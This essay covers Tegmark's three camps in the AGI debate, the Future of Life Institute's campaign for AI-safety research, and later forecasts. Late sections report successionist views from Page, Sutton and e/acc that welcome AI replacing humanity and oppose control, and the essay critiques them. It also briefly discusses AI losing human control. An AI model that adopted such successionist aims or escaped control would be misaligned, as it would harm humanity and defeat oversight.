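# The "beneficial-AI movement": Max Tegmark's name for the middle camp in the debate over AGI

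## The three camps in Life 3.0

The "beneficial-AI movement" is one of three main schools of expert opinion on human-level artificial intelligence that the physicist Max Tegmark named in *Life 3.0* (2017). Its members think that such AI will probably arrive this century and could turn out very well, provided that people do the hard work of making it safe. The other two schools are not worried, the "digital utopians" because they are almost certain that the result will be good, and the "techno-skeptics" because they think human-level AI is centuries away. From the start, the movement's name also covered a campaign by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit Tegmark had founded with four others in 2014. By 2025 he was dividing safety-minded people into two opposing camps.

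Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spent much of his career on cosmology. *Life 3.0* is a popular book about what AI may do to jobs, laws and weapons in the coming decades, and to life in the universe over far longer spans. The title comes from a way of classifying living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. "Hardware" means the body, and "software" means the knowledge and algorithms a creature uses to process what it senses and decide what to do. A bacterium is Life 1.0 because its hardware and software change only through evolution, over many generations. Humans are Life 2.0. They can rewrite much of their software by learning, for example, a language or a profession, but apart from small upgrades such as pacemakers and artificial knees, they keep the bodies evolution gave them. Life 3.0 could redesign both. It does not exist yet,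 but Tegmark reports that many AI researchers think progress in AI may bring it about within a century.

Most of the argument depends on a few definitions from chapter 1. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals, whether the goals are good or bad. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. AI-safety research aims to make AI systems, including future AGI, do what people intend and remain under control.

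### Two questions

Tegmark says the controversy over AGI mixes up the question of when (if ever) it will come with the question of what it will mean for humanity. He sorts the experts into camps by their answers and introduces each camp through people he has met.

The chief digital utopian is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Tegmark describes hearing Page and Elon Musk argue about AI late into the night on July 18, 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay all this, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking how Page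 could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior merely because they were made of silicon.

Tegmark's second question for sorting the camps is whether AGI will be good for *humanity*. Musk asked Page for a forecast, but Page's reply, as reported, was at least partly a moral position about what is good for life in general. Someone could accept that humans might lose their place and still side with Page. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom Tegmark also counts as a utopian, is more reassuring about the future of humans. Wait But Why (2015) quotes his view that superintelligence will be embedded in human bodies and brains, so that it will reflect human values "because it will be us". Kurzweil expected AGI by 2029 and a transformed world by 2045.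 The utopian label therefore covers both people who expect humans to do well and people who would be content if humanity's successors did.

The school also includes Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton. Moravec, a roboticist, inspired a generation of utopians with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), defended the school's position at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

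The techno-skeptics are also unworried, but for a different reason. They think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it won't happen for hundreds of years, so worrying about it now is silly. Andrew Ng, former chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Ng also told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk could be a harmful distraction that slows progress. Rodney Brooks, the former MIT professor behind the Roomba robotic vacuum cleaner, said at a birthday party in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed afterwards to ask whether he meant 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%. Just isn't going to happen."

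Tegmark presents the skeptics as a school to take seriously, but a few pages later he lists certainty like Brooks's among the common myths about AI. His evidence is two famous misjudgments. The better example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a great expert can be badly wrong, but not that skeptics usually are. Tegmark also gives examples of predictions that were too optimistic, such as the flying cars that never came and the proposal in which the founders of AI expected significant advances from one summer's work in 1956. He treats certainty that AGI *will* come this century as a myth as well, and concludes that nobody knows whether it will. When the organizers polled AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference, the median guess for human-level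 AGI was 2055, and some guessed hundreds of years or more.

Tegmark himself belongs to the remaining camp, the beneficial-AI movement. Its spokesman in the chapter is Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, whom Tegmark met in a Paris café in June 2014. Progress in the field had persuaded Russell that AGI this century was a real possibility. He was hopeful but did not think a good outcome was guaranteed, and he thought some of the questions that would decide it were so hard that research had to begin now to produce answers in time.

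This camp worries that an AGI could be competent at pursuing the wrong goals, not that it would be malicious. Tegmark gives the example of a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. The engineer in charge has nothing against ants, but the ants drown anyway. The beneficial-AI movement wants to keep humanity out of the ants' position. Tegmark acknowledges that the worry is old. Alan Turing and the mathematician Irving J. Good voiced it more than half a century before the book, and in the decade before its publication a handful of independent thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had worked on it with little effect on mainstream AI research.

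In the epilogue, Tegmark calls the camp's attitude "mindful optimism", a term he takes from a talk by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. A mindful optimist expects good things only if people plan and work for them, unlike someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow whatever people do.

### The Luddites, and a blogger's map

In the caption to his figure of the scheme, Tegmark adds a fourth group, the Luddites (named after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s), who "are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI". He says almost nothing else about them, and gives them no section of their own, no named champion and no argument. The summary at the end of the chapter lists only three camps.

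Tegmark never explicitly explains why he leaves the Luddites out of the three schools. He says he takes those schools seriously because each includes world-leading experts, so presumably he thought the Luddites had none. Before 2015, he writes, mainstream researchers often dismissed talk of AI risk as "Luddite scaremongering", and some who were privately concerned kept quiet for fear of looking like technophobes. He lists the idea that only Luddites worry about AI as a myth, and recalls that the audience in Puerto Rico laughed when Russell mentioned it. Giving the Luddites a separate spot on the figure let him distinguish them from the worried researchers.

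Tegmark credits part of the figure to Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why. In January 2015, Urban had combined the same two questions, when AGI will come and whether it will be good or bad, in one chart of expert views. In a notice on FLI's website, also titled *Wait But Why*, Melody Guan (2015) called Urban's two-part series a "perfect primer for the layperson".

Urban's chart gave the camps place names. Most experts fell into a broad "Main Camp", and over three quarters of them into two neighborhoods within it. Kurzweil was on "Confident Corner". Yudkowsky was on "Anxious Avenue", with Musk and others who found both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes plausible and did not know which to expect. "Panicked Prairie" and "Hopeless Hills" were farther out, on the pessimistic edge. Tegmark kept the two questions but changed the labels. Roughly the group that Wait But Why had called anxious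 became the beneficial-AI movement, a name that describes their purpose instead of their mood. Panicked Prairie and Hopeless Hills have no exact equivalent in the book, where the only pessimists on the figure oppose AI altogether.

### The insurance argument

Tegmark argues for acting now largely by comparing AI-safety research to home insurance. People buy insurance because their house might burn down, even if they think a fire is unlikely. In the same way, he argues, a non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest investment in AI-safety research. He adds that some of the safety problems may take decades to solve, so it would be rash to leave them until just before someone switches on an AGI.

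The comparison is slightly off. Insurance pays out after the fire and does nothing to prevent it, and after a catastrophe of the size that Tegmark has in mind there might be nobody left to collect. Safety research is more like fitting sprinklers. On a simple expected-value reckoning it is worth the money if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of disaster without the research, r is the fraction of that probability that the research removes, L is the loss and C is the cost.

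Tegmark gives no figures for this argument, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 2%, a $1 billion research program would cut that chance by a tenth, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.1 × $100 trillion, or $200 billion, which is 200 times the program's cost. The program would still break even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 10,000. So a person can think the utopians expect AGI far too soon and still be willing to pay for the research.

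This is also why Tegmark's email to Brooks was more than pedantry. Being 99% certain that AGI won't come leaves a 1% chance that it will. If AGI then had a one-in-five chance of going badly wrong (another invented number), p would be 0.2% and the same program would save $20 billion in expectation. At 100% certainty, it would save nothing. But Brooks was speaking only of Tegmark's lifetime, and could have added that there would be plenty of time to start the research later.

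The insurance argument does not extend to halting AI development. Suppose a halt would remove half of the risk but cost $10 trillion in lost benefits. It would save $1 trillion in expectation if the chance of catastrophe is 2%, which is not worth the cost, but $15 trillion if the chance is 30%, which is. The case for a halt therefore depends on the size of the risk, which the insurance argument lets people leave open. That is its great strength for building a coalition, since people with very different estimates can accept it. But for the same reason, their agreement on research is little evidence of what else they would support.

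The comparison also doesn't show that the research would work, and r could even be negative. In December 2014, before agreeing to fund such research, Musk raised with Tegmark the concern that a safety program might create a false sense of security and let reckless developers continue while paying lip service to safety. Ng's complaint about distraction bears on C, which is larger than the research budget if worry slows useful AI. L is also hard to bound. Elsewhere in the book, Tegmark writes of life flourishing for billions of years, and if the loss includes all of that, even a minute probability would justify enormous sacrifices, including a halt. The word "modest" keeps the argument from reaching that conclusion.

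### How well the sorting holds together

Among the three schools, the beneficial-AI movement is at one end, since it is the only one that worries. It is in the middle only if the Luddites, whom the book hardly discusses, are counted too. The utopians are then on one side, sure of a good outcome, and the Luddites are on the other, sure of a bad one. Tegmark used this second arrangement in publicity for the book. In Cosmic Log's *A user's guide to tomorrow's superintelligent AI* (2017), he calls two camps exaggerated, the people who see nothing to worry about and the people who foresee a Terminator-style nightmare, and offers his own mindful optimism as the alternative.

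The camps also differ in kind. Digital utopianism and techno-skepticism, as Tegmark describes them, are opinions that a person could hold without ever meeting another believer, while the beneficial-AI movement has an organization, conferences, an open letter and a research program. Its section in chapter 1 opens with Russell's views but within a few paragraphs becomes a history of FLI. Tegmark is open about his part in this. He dedicates the book to the FLI team and tells their story in the epilogue. In *Superintelligence survey*, on FLI's website, Tegmark (2017) used the book to invite the public into the conversation. Still, he was recruiting for one of the camps he described, and the people in the other two did not choose their names.

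In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of the book, Leonardo Impett grants that AI researchers take part in the AI-safety milieu but thinks the movement did not grow up among concerned engineers in machine-learning laboratories. He sees it instead as a circle of science popularizers with "an admixture of wealthy industrialists". Tegmark's own account mostly supports this view of the movement's origins. He writes that the early work came from people who were not professional AI researchers, and that FLI's founders were outsiders who had to win over the field's leaders. The movement's origins don't settle whether those leaders were right to be persuaded.

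Tegmark's criterion for belonging to the movement varies within a single chapter. In the closing summary, members view AGI as *likely* this century. In the passage on Russell, it is a *real possibility*, and the insurance argument requires only a non-negligible chance. Someone who puts the odds at 5% would meet the last criterion but not the first.

The people don't fit neatly into the camps either. Ng is the leading techno-skeptic, yet Tegmark says he knows personally that Ng cares about AI safety and gives priority to nearer problems because he expects AGI later. They disagree about which problems to work on first, a much smaller disagreement than the Mars remark suggests. Tegmark blames the media for making such gaps look wide. The epilogue describes a January 2017 panel where Kurzweil, from the utopian side, agreed with Musk, Russell and Bostrom that superintelligence would probably come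 and that safety research was important.

Tegmark doesn't say how many experts belong to each camp. The closest substitute is a 2013 survey, summarized by Wait But Why, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts how AGI would affect humanity. On average, the experts gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome and a 31% chance to a bad or extremely bad one. This average resembles the beneficial-AI movement's view, but a mix of confident utopians and confident pessimists could have produced the same numbers.

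## The Future of Life Institute's campaign for beneficial AI

FLI's founders were Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had promised up to $100,000 a year. The institute chose its first goal on March 15, 2014, when about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area met to brainstorm at Tegmark's house. They thought biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention too but, according to Tegmark, they wanted to start by making AI-safety research mainstream.

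The difficulty was partly social, since worried researchers who kept quiet could make others who were worried think they were alone. FLI's remedy was to get respected people to speak up together, in words so mild that they risked little by doing so.

The campaign began with an op-ed suggested by Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT. Stuart Russell and Stephen Hawking agreed to join him and Tegmark as co-authors. The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected it. Tegmark then posted it on his Huffington Post blog, Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the front page, and press coverage of AI safety continued for the rest of 2014. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* added to the coverage that fall, as did Musk, who had tweeted in August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

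Some of the media attention did not help FLI's cause. That fall Musk spoke at MIT for an hour about space exploration, and at the end a student asked him about AI. Most of the press reported only one phrase from his answer, "we are summoning the demon". Tegmark concluded that journalists had an incentive to play up divisions, while FLI was looking for common ground.

### Puerto Rico

FLI's conference opened on January 2, 2015, in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organizers barred journalists and imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. They chose a beach resort in midwinter, used Tallinn's money to make the event free, and gave it the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Most importantly, Russell helped them bring AI leaders from universities and companies onto the organizing committee, including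 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought a year earlier.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts the attendance at roughly 70 researchers. The group photograph in *Life 3.0* shows how wide the coalition was. It includes all three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), as well as Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley nonprofit that had studied the dangers of superintelligence for years. Richard Sutton, a digital utopian, and Thomas Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also attended.

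The participants disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and the organizers did not try to settle the question. Tegmark wanted to shift the conversation "from worrying to working", which meant agreeing on research projects that someone could start right away. FLI had collected ideas in advance, with help from Russell and a group of volunteers, and the participants revised the list. Nearly all of them then signed an open letter endorsing it.

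### What the signatures meant

The letter was titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark sums it up as redefining the field's goal from undirected intelligence to beneficial intelligence, but its wording was more modest. In the sentence quoted in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommend more research to ensure that "increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The letter's most alarming word was "pitfalls". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), the letter concerned both narrow AI, such as the software behind a Google search, and general AI at or above the human level. People worried only about buggy software could therefore sign it as easily as those who feared extinction.

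Musk tweeted a link to the letter on January 11, and it eventually collected more than eight thousand signatures. Volunteers checked them by hand to remove fake ones such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet". Many of the most prominent people in AI signed, which Tegmark says made it harder to claim that people concerned about safety didn't know what they were talking about.

It is less clear what the signers thought they were endorsing. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, contributed to the letter and sat on the conference's superintelligence panel with Yudkowsky and Musk, but he told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that studying it was a job for a few people. He was more concerned about problems such as a mortgage company's software digging too deep into an applicant's data. He said the letter was an attempt to calm the hysteria in the press while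 raising nearer problems. FLI does not seem to have minded, since Tegmark quotes a line from the article and calls it his team's favorite among the hundreds they saw.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that sent people to the conference, had the same doubt. It was unsure how far the signers meant to support research on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they did mean to support it, experts were taking the problem seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so. This argument is a little too convenient, because it means the letter could never count against the worry. It also doesn't cover Selman, who had thought about the risk and judged it small.

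### Musk's $10 million

AI-safety research had little funding before 2015. Tegmark writes that government agencies had given it essentially no support, and GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. On December 27, 2014, after some hesitation, Musk offered FLI $5 million over three years and asked in the same email whether to make it $10 million. He announced the gift in Puerto Rico on January 4 but did not name the sum, because SpaceX had an important rocket launch in two days and its team did not want competing headlines. The figure became public on January 15.

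A week later FLI opened an online portal for applications. About 300 teams asked for roughly $100 million in total, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers picked 37 of them. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* puts this first round at $7 million, an average of about $190,000 per team. The Future of Life Institute's *Our position on AI* describes it as the first peer-reviewed grants program aimed at keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial.

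The call for proposals covered far more than superintelligence. It included methods for proving that a program meets its specification and for keeping human control over a running system, as well as liability law, privacy, autonomous weapons and how a society with few jobs could flourish. GiveWell called the agenda very broad and open to several interpretations. Still, the 300 applications are better evidence of interest than the 8,000 signatures because a proposal takes work to write, though researchers will also follow money into topics they would otherwise ignore.

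### Where the phrase came from, and what "beneficial" did

The phrase "beneficial-AI movement" was in print by December 24, 2015, well over a year before *Life 3.0*. That month Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had attributed the growing concern about AI to "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the goal of the beneficial-AI movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue. (FLI held to this position until 2023, when it called for a pause.) Three days later Tegmark, in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, wrote that 2015 would be remembered as the year the movement "went mainstream".

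The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* also uses the phrase, and shares whole passages with the book's first chapter, including the one about the ants. This page also predates the book. Tegmark made it for his talk at the 2016 Effective Altruism Global conference, according to a newsletter the institute sent out at the end of that year. But the page now recommends *Life 3.0*, so someone has updated it since, which makes it weaker evidence for the date of the phrase than the reply to Atkinson. The median forecast in the Puerto Rico poll is 2045 on the page and 2055 in the book, without explanation in either.

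One of the first known uses of the name was in a defense against the charge of Luddism. The word "beneficial" suited that purpose because it committed nobody to a view of how dangerous AI was. Chita-Tegmark had applied similar reasoning to the institute itself, insisting on a name as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. FLI held that the best way to win was to speed up the wisdom through safety research, without holding back the technology, a position that an engineer at Google could accept without criticizing the company.

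FLI did oppose one use of AI: offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed another of its open letters, which called for a ban on them. Atkinson objected that such efforts would harm the AI field and national security. Russell and Tegmark compared the signers to the biologists and chemists who had backed the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose fields continued to flourish afterward.

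The term "beneficial" was too broad to separate making AI safe from making AI. Musk and other entrepreneurs launched OpenAI in December 2015 with a billion-dollar commitment, and Russell and Tegmark promptly counted the whole sum as investment in beneficial-AI research. The book lists OpenAI among the signs that AI-safety research was "here to stay", along with a partnership for beneficial AI formed by Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. But OpenAI set out to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe, and the six companies were already competing to build it. A company could therefore join the movement without changing its plans, which was close to Musk's earlier worry about lip service to safety.

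### Asilomar

In January 2017, FLI held a larger conference at Asilomar, California. This time the guests included the leading utopians Larry Page and Ray Kurzweil and the leading skeptic Andrew Ng. The deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also came, as did Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. At a technical workshop just before the conference, FLI's grant winners showed slide after slide of mathematics. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that he knew FLI had succeeded in establishing a research field once the meetings got boring.

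The main product was a list of principles. Lucas Perry of FLI read the many reports on AI that governments, universities and professional bodies had published and collected their recommendations. The FLI team condensed these into one list and sent it to the participants for comment a month ahead. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles that interested them, and FLI then surveyed everyone on each version. The final list included only principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported, which excluded some of Tegmark's favorites. It had twenty-three principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. More than a thousand AI researchers later signed it.

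The first principle repeats the aim that Tegmark had found in the 2015 letter, to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Others go well beyond that letter. Principle 21 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that can repeatedly improve or copy themselves. Tegmark says there was "no way" that the Puerto Rico meeting could have adopted such language two years earlier. Selman's change of view supports this claim. He had played down superintelligence in 2015, but at Asilomar he agreed with Kurzweil, Musk and the rest of their panel that it was probable.

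Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound like praise of motherhood, but argues that many have "real teeth", as one can see by negating them. "Superintelligence is impossible!", for instance, violates principle 19, which advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. But these constraints are fairly weak. Ng could accept principle 19 and still think superintelligence was a very long way off. Principle 21 calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so everyone can use their own estimate of the impact, much as with the insurance argument. The principle on races is more demanding, since it says that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. But the principles name nobody to check that they do, and none of the 23 calls for a slowdown.

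### Outsiders and insiders

Leonardo Impett objects in New Left Review that the movement did not grow up among working engineers, and he is right about how the campaign started. Physicists had the idea, Tallinn paid for the first conference and Musk paid for most of the grants. Tegmark recalls that in Puerto Rico he viewed most AI researchers with "a combination of respect and fear". Impett also complains that the book disregards the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. He adds that many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything, though language models have since made that doubt harder to defend.

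Outsiders can win over a profession, and FLI had AI researchers working with it early on. Russell helped write the op-ed and the letter, and Hassabis helped organize the Puerto Rico conference. After the first grants, AI researchers increasingly used their own time and resources to run safety workshops, usually at the field's regular conferences. These workshops are stronger evidence of researchers' support than signatures on a letter.

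A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is a better check, since it did not rely on people who had chosen to sign something. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, nearly half wanted more safety research than the field was doing, and only 11% thought safety already had too high a priority. Two thirds considered the problem that Russell described at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. The typical researcher, then, had come to accept AI safety as respectable but not urgent, which is roughly what FLI had asked for in its mild letters. It is hard to tell how much of this was FLI's doing, because Bostrom's book appeared in the same period, and so did striking advances in AI, such as DeepMind's victory over a Go champion.

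By the end of the decade, FLI was one of several funders. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2018 as a year of steadier activity, with a regular newsletter, a new online forum for alignment research and annual fellowships from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had added to Musk's gift in 2015. In 2019, it gave $55 million over five years to launch a center for research on AI and security, nearly eight times the total of FLI's first round of grants.

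## How well the two outer camps describe the later debate

Tegmark's division into camps depends heavily on when people expect superhuman AGI. In 2017 the techno-skeptics thought it was centuries away, while most people who worried about it thought it was decades away. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave an aggregate date of 2061 for human-level AI. When AI Impacts (2022) repeated the survey, the date was 2059, only two years earlier.

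Researchers' forecasts of AGI changed a good deal after ChatGPT came out. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions as in an earlier survey. Their median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts. The review also warns that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially. When the researchers were asked about machines that can do every *occupation*, which sounds like much the same thing, the date was 2116. The typical researcher therefore looked like a member of the beneficial-AI movement when asked about tasks, but not far from a techno-skeptic when asked about occupations.

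The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer forecast from a panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though panel medians don't necessarily multiply exactly. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, also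 gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

That leaves about 20% for everything else, including "hundreds of years". Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among the people who entered its 2025 forecasting survey, though they are hardly a random sample. Epoch AI found that entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so one year of results did not favor either group.

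Experts have also underestimated near-term AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. By October, AI was working at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, a trend Jack Clark of Anthropic described in *Import AI 477* (2026).

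Few experts now belong to a camp defined by the view that AGI is "hundreds of years" away, and the best-known skeptics mostly rely on arguments other than that timeline, though none of this proves that AGI is near.

### Good for people, or good without them

The utopian label covered both the forecast that AI would be good for people and the judgment that the future would be good even if AI replaced them, though a person can hold either view without the other. Someone might expect AI to wipe out humanity and welcome that outcome. Tegmark's figure has no category for that person, because the only pessimists it shows oppose AI.

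Larry Page seems to have held both views in 2015, but the newest evidence comes from an opponent, Elon Musk, who testified in April 2026 in a lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's recollection that Page had predicted an AI utopia. In Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk goes further and says Page thought the end of humanity would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk had a reason to tell it this way, because the story supports his account of why he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit. Tegmark heard the two men argue in 2015 and gives a milder version. Page has largely stayed out of public debate on AI safety, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*, so nobody outside his circle can say whether he has changed his mind.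 He has kept working on AI. The Decoder's *Google co-founder Larry Page launches Dynatomics, a new AI company for manufacturing* describes a small team using language models to design objects for factories to make.

Richard Sutton is much more explicit. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. He also opposes centralized control based on fear. People now often call this position successionism, because it welcomes AI as humanity's successor.

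In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. His reasons were that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and that there is no consensus on how to run the world. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

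The argument depends heavily on the absence of a common authority, since governments that could agree on limits might at least delay the later steps. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that succession will happen. Inevitability alone is not a reason for pride, since death is also inevitable and few people take pride in it. Sutton partly concedes this when he says people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, or see them as strangers and be horrified. Which response makes sense depends on things the argument leaves out, such as whether the successors would have any experiences and whether they would care about anything that people value.

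In the 2026 panel survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These results are optimistic, but far from the near-certainty that defined a digital utopian. The question also covered all AI, and most of these experts doubted that AGI would arrive within that period.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the closest thing the utopians have to a successor movement, and it includes both halves of digital utopianism. It began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who at first wrote anonymously as "Beff Jezos". Its early texts describe life and civilization as processes that capture and use ever more energy, and they express no special loyalty to biological life, a position close to Page's and Sutton's. But the investor Marc Andreessen,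 who adopted the label, appealed to human welfare in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented.

Supporters of e/acc share a demand for speed and a hostility to regulation. Utopianism in the book was more an expectation than a demand, though Page did complain that paranoia would cause delay. Someone can also want speed without expecting AGI soon. Ege Erdil, for example, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but has argued publicly that AGI is decades off.

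### Skeptics after "hundreds of years"

Andrew Ng still expects a long wait for AGI, but his current forecast, unlike his earlier one, would not have stood out in 2017. In PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, from February 2026, he defines AGI much as Tegmark does and says the industry is decades away. Ng had called AGI a term of hype and proposed a new test for it in his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

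Ng now disagrees with the worriers about how dangerous AI is. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view in September 2026 that companies stoke fears of extinction for publicity and to shape regulation. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that big companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. The charge about motives could be true of some companies without making the risk any smaller. His estimate of the risk matters more, because at those odds the hypothetical $1 billion research program from the insurance argument would save only $1 million in expectation, far less than its cost.

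But it is hard to be that sure of anything so new. If there is one chance in a thousand that Ng's reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000. That is a thousand times his figure and the risk at which the program breaks even.

Rodney Brooks has moved less. His main argument in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, posted in August 2026, is that people confuse the speed of research and hype with the much slower speed of deployment. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies that reshaped the world economy took over 50 years of use at scale. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway. In 2026 he could hail a self-driving car in San Francisco, but it dropped him at the wrong place. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting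 shorter, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. It often is, but none of his examples could do any of the work of its own deployment, as AGI might.

Brooks deserves credit for publishing dated predictions in January 2018 and scoring them every year. However, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, makes the scoring a little easier on himself. He has a category for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but that he argues fall short of what people were promised, such as robotaxis that rely on remote human helpers. He also expects trouble from today's systems. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that language models will need many mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", most of them not yet invented. Developing them would be similar to the research FLI funded in 2015.

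The fullest version of the deployment argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. They compare AI to electric power. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but accept that it may change society as much as electricity did. They expect this to take decades.

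They also distinguish capability from power. In their view, a very capable system is dangerous only if it has the access and authority to affect the world, and people can limit both. They prefer many ordinary defenses, such as better cybersecurity and rules for particular uses, to restrictions on who may build advanced AI. Little of this depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects a laboratory to announce it next year can still think that hospitals and courts will take a generation to change.

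The argument is weaker for harms that can happen before AI is widely adopted. An AI agent with internet access could do damage long before most businesses have reorganized around it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled systems make bad products, and that law and commercial interest will keep them out of high-stakes roles. Their answer relies on institutions to prevent harm, and people in Tegmark's camp are much less willing to do that.

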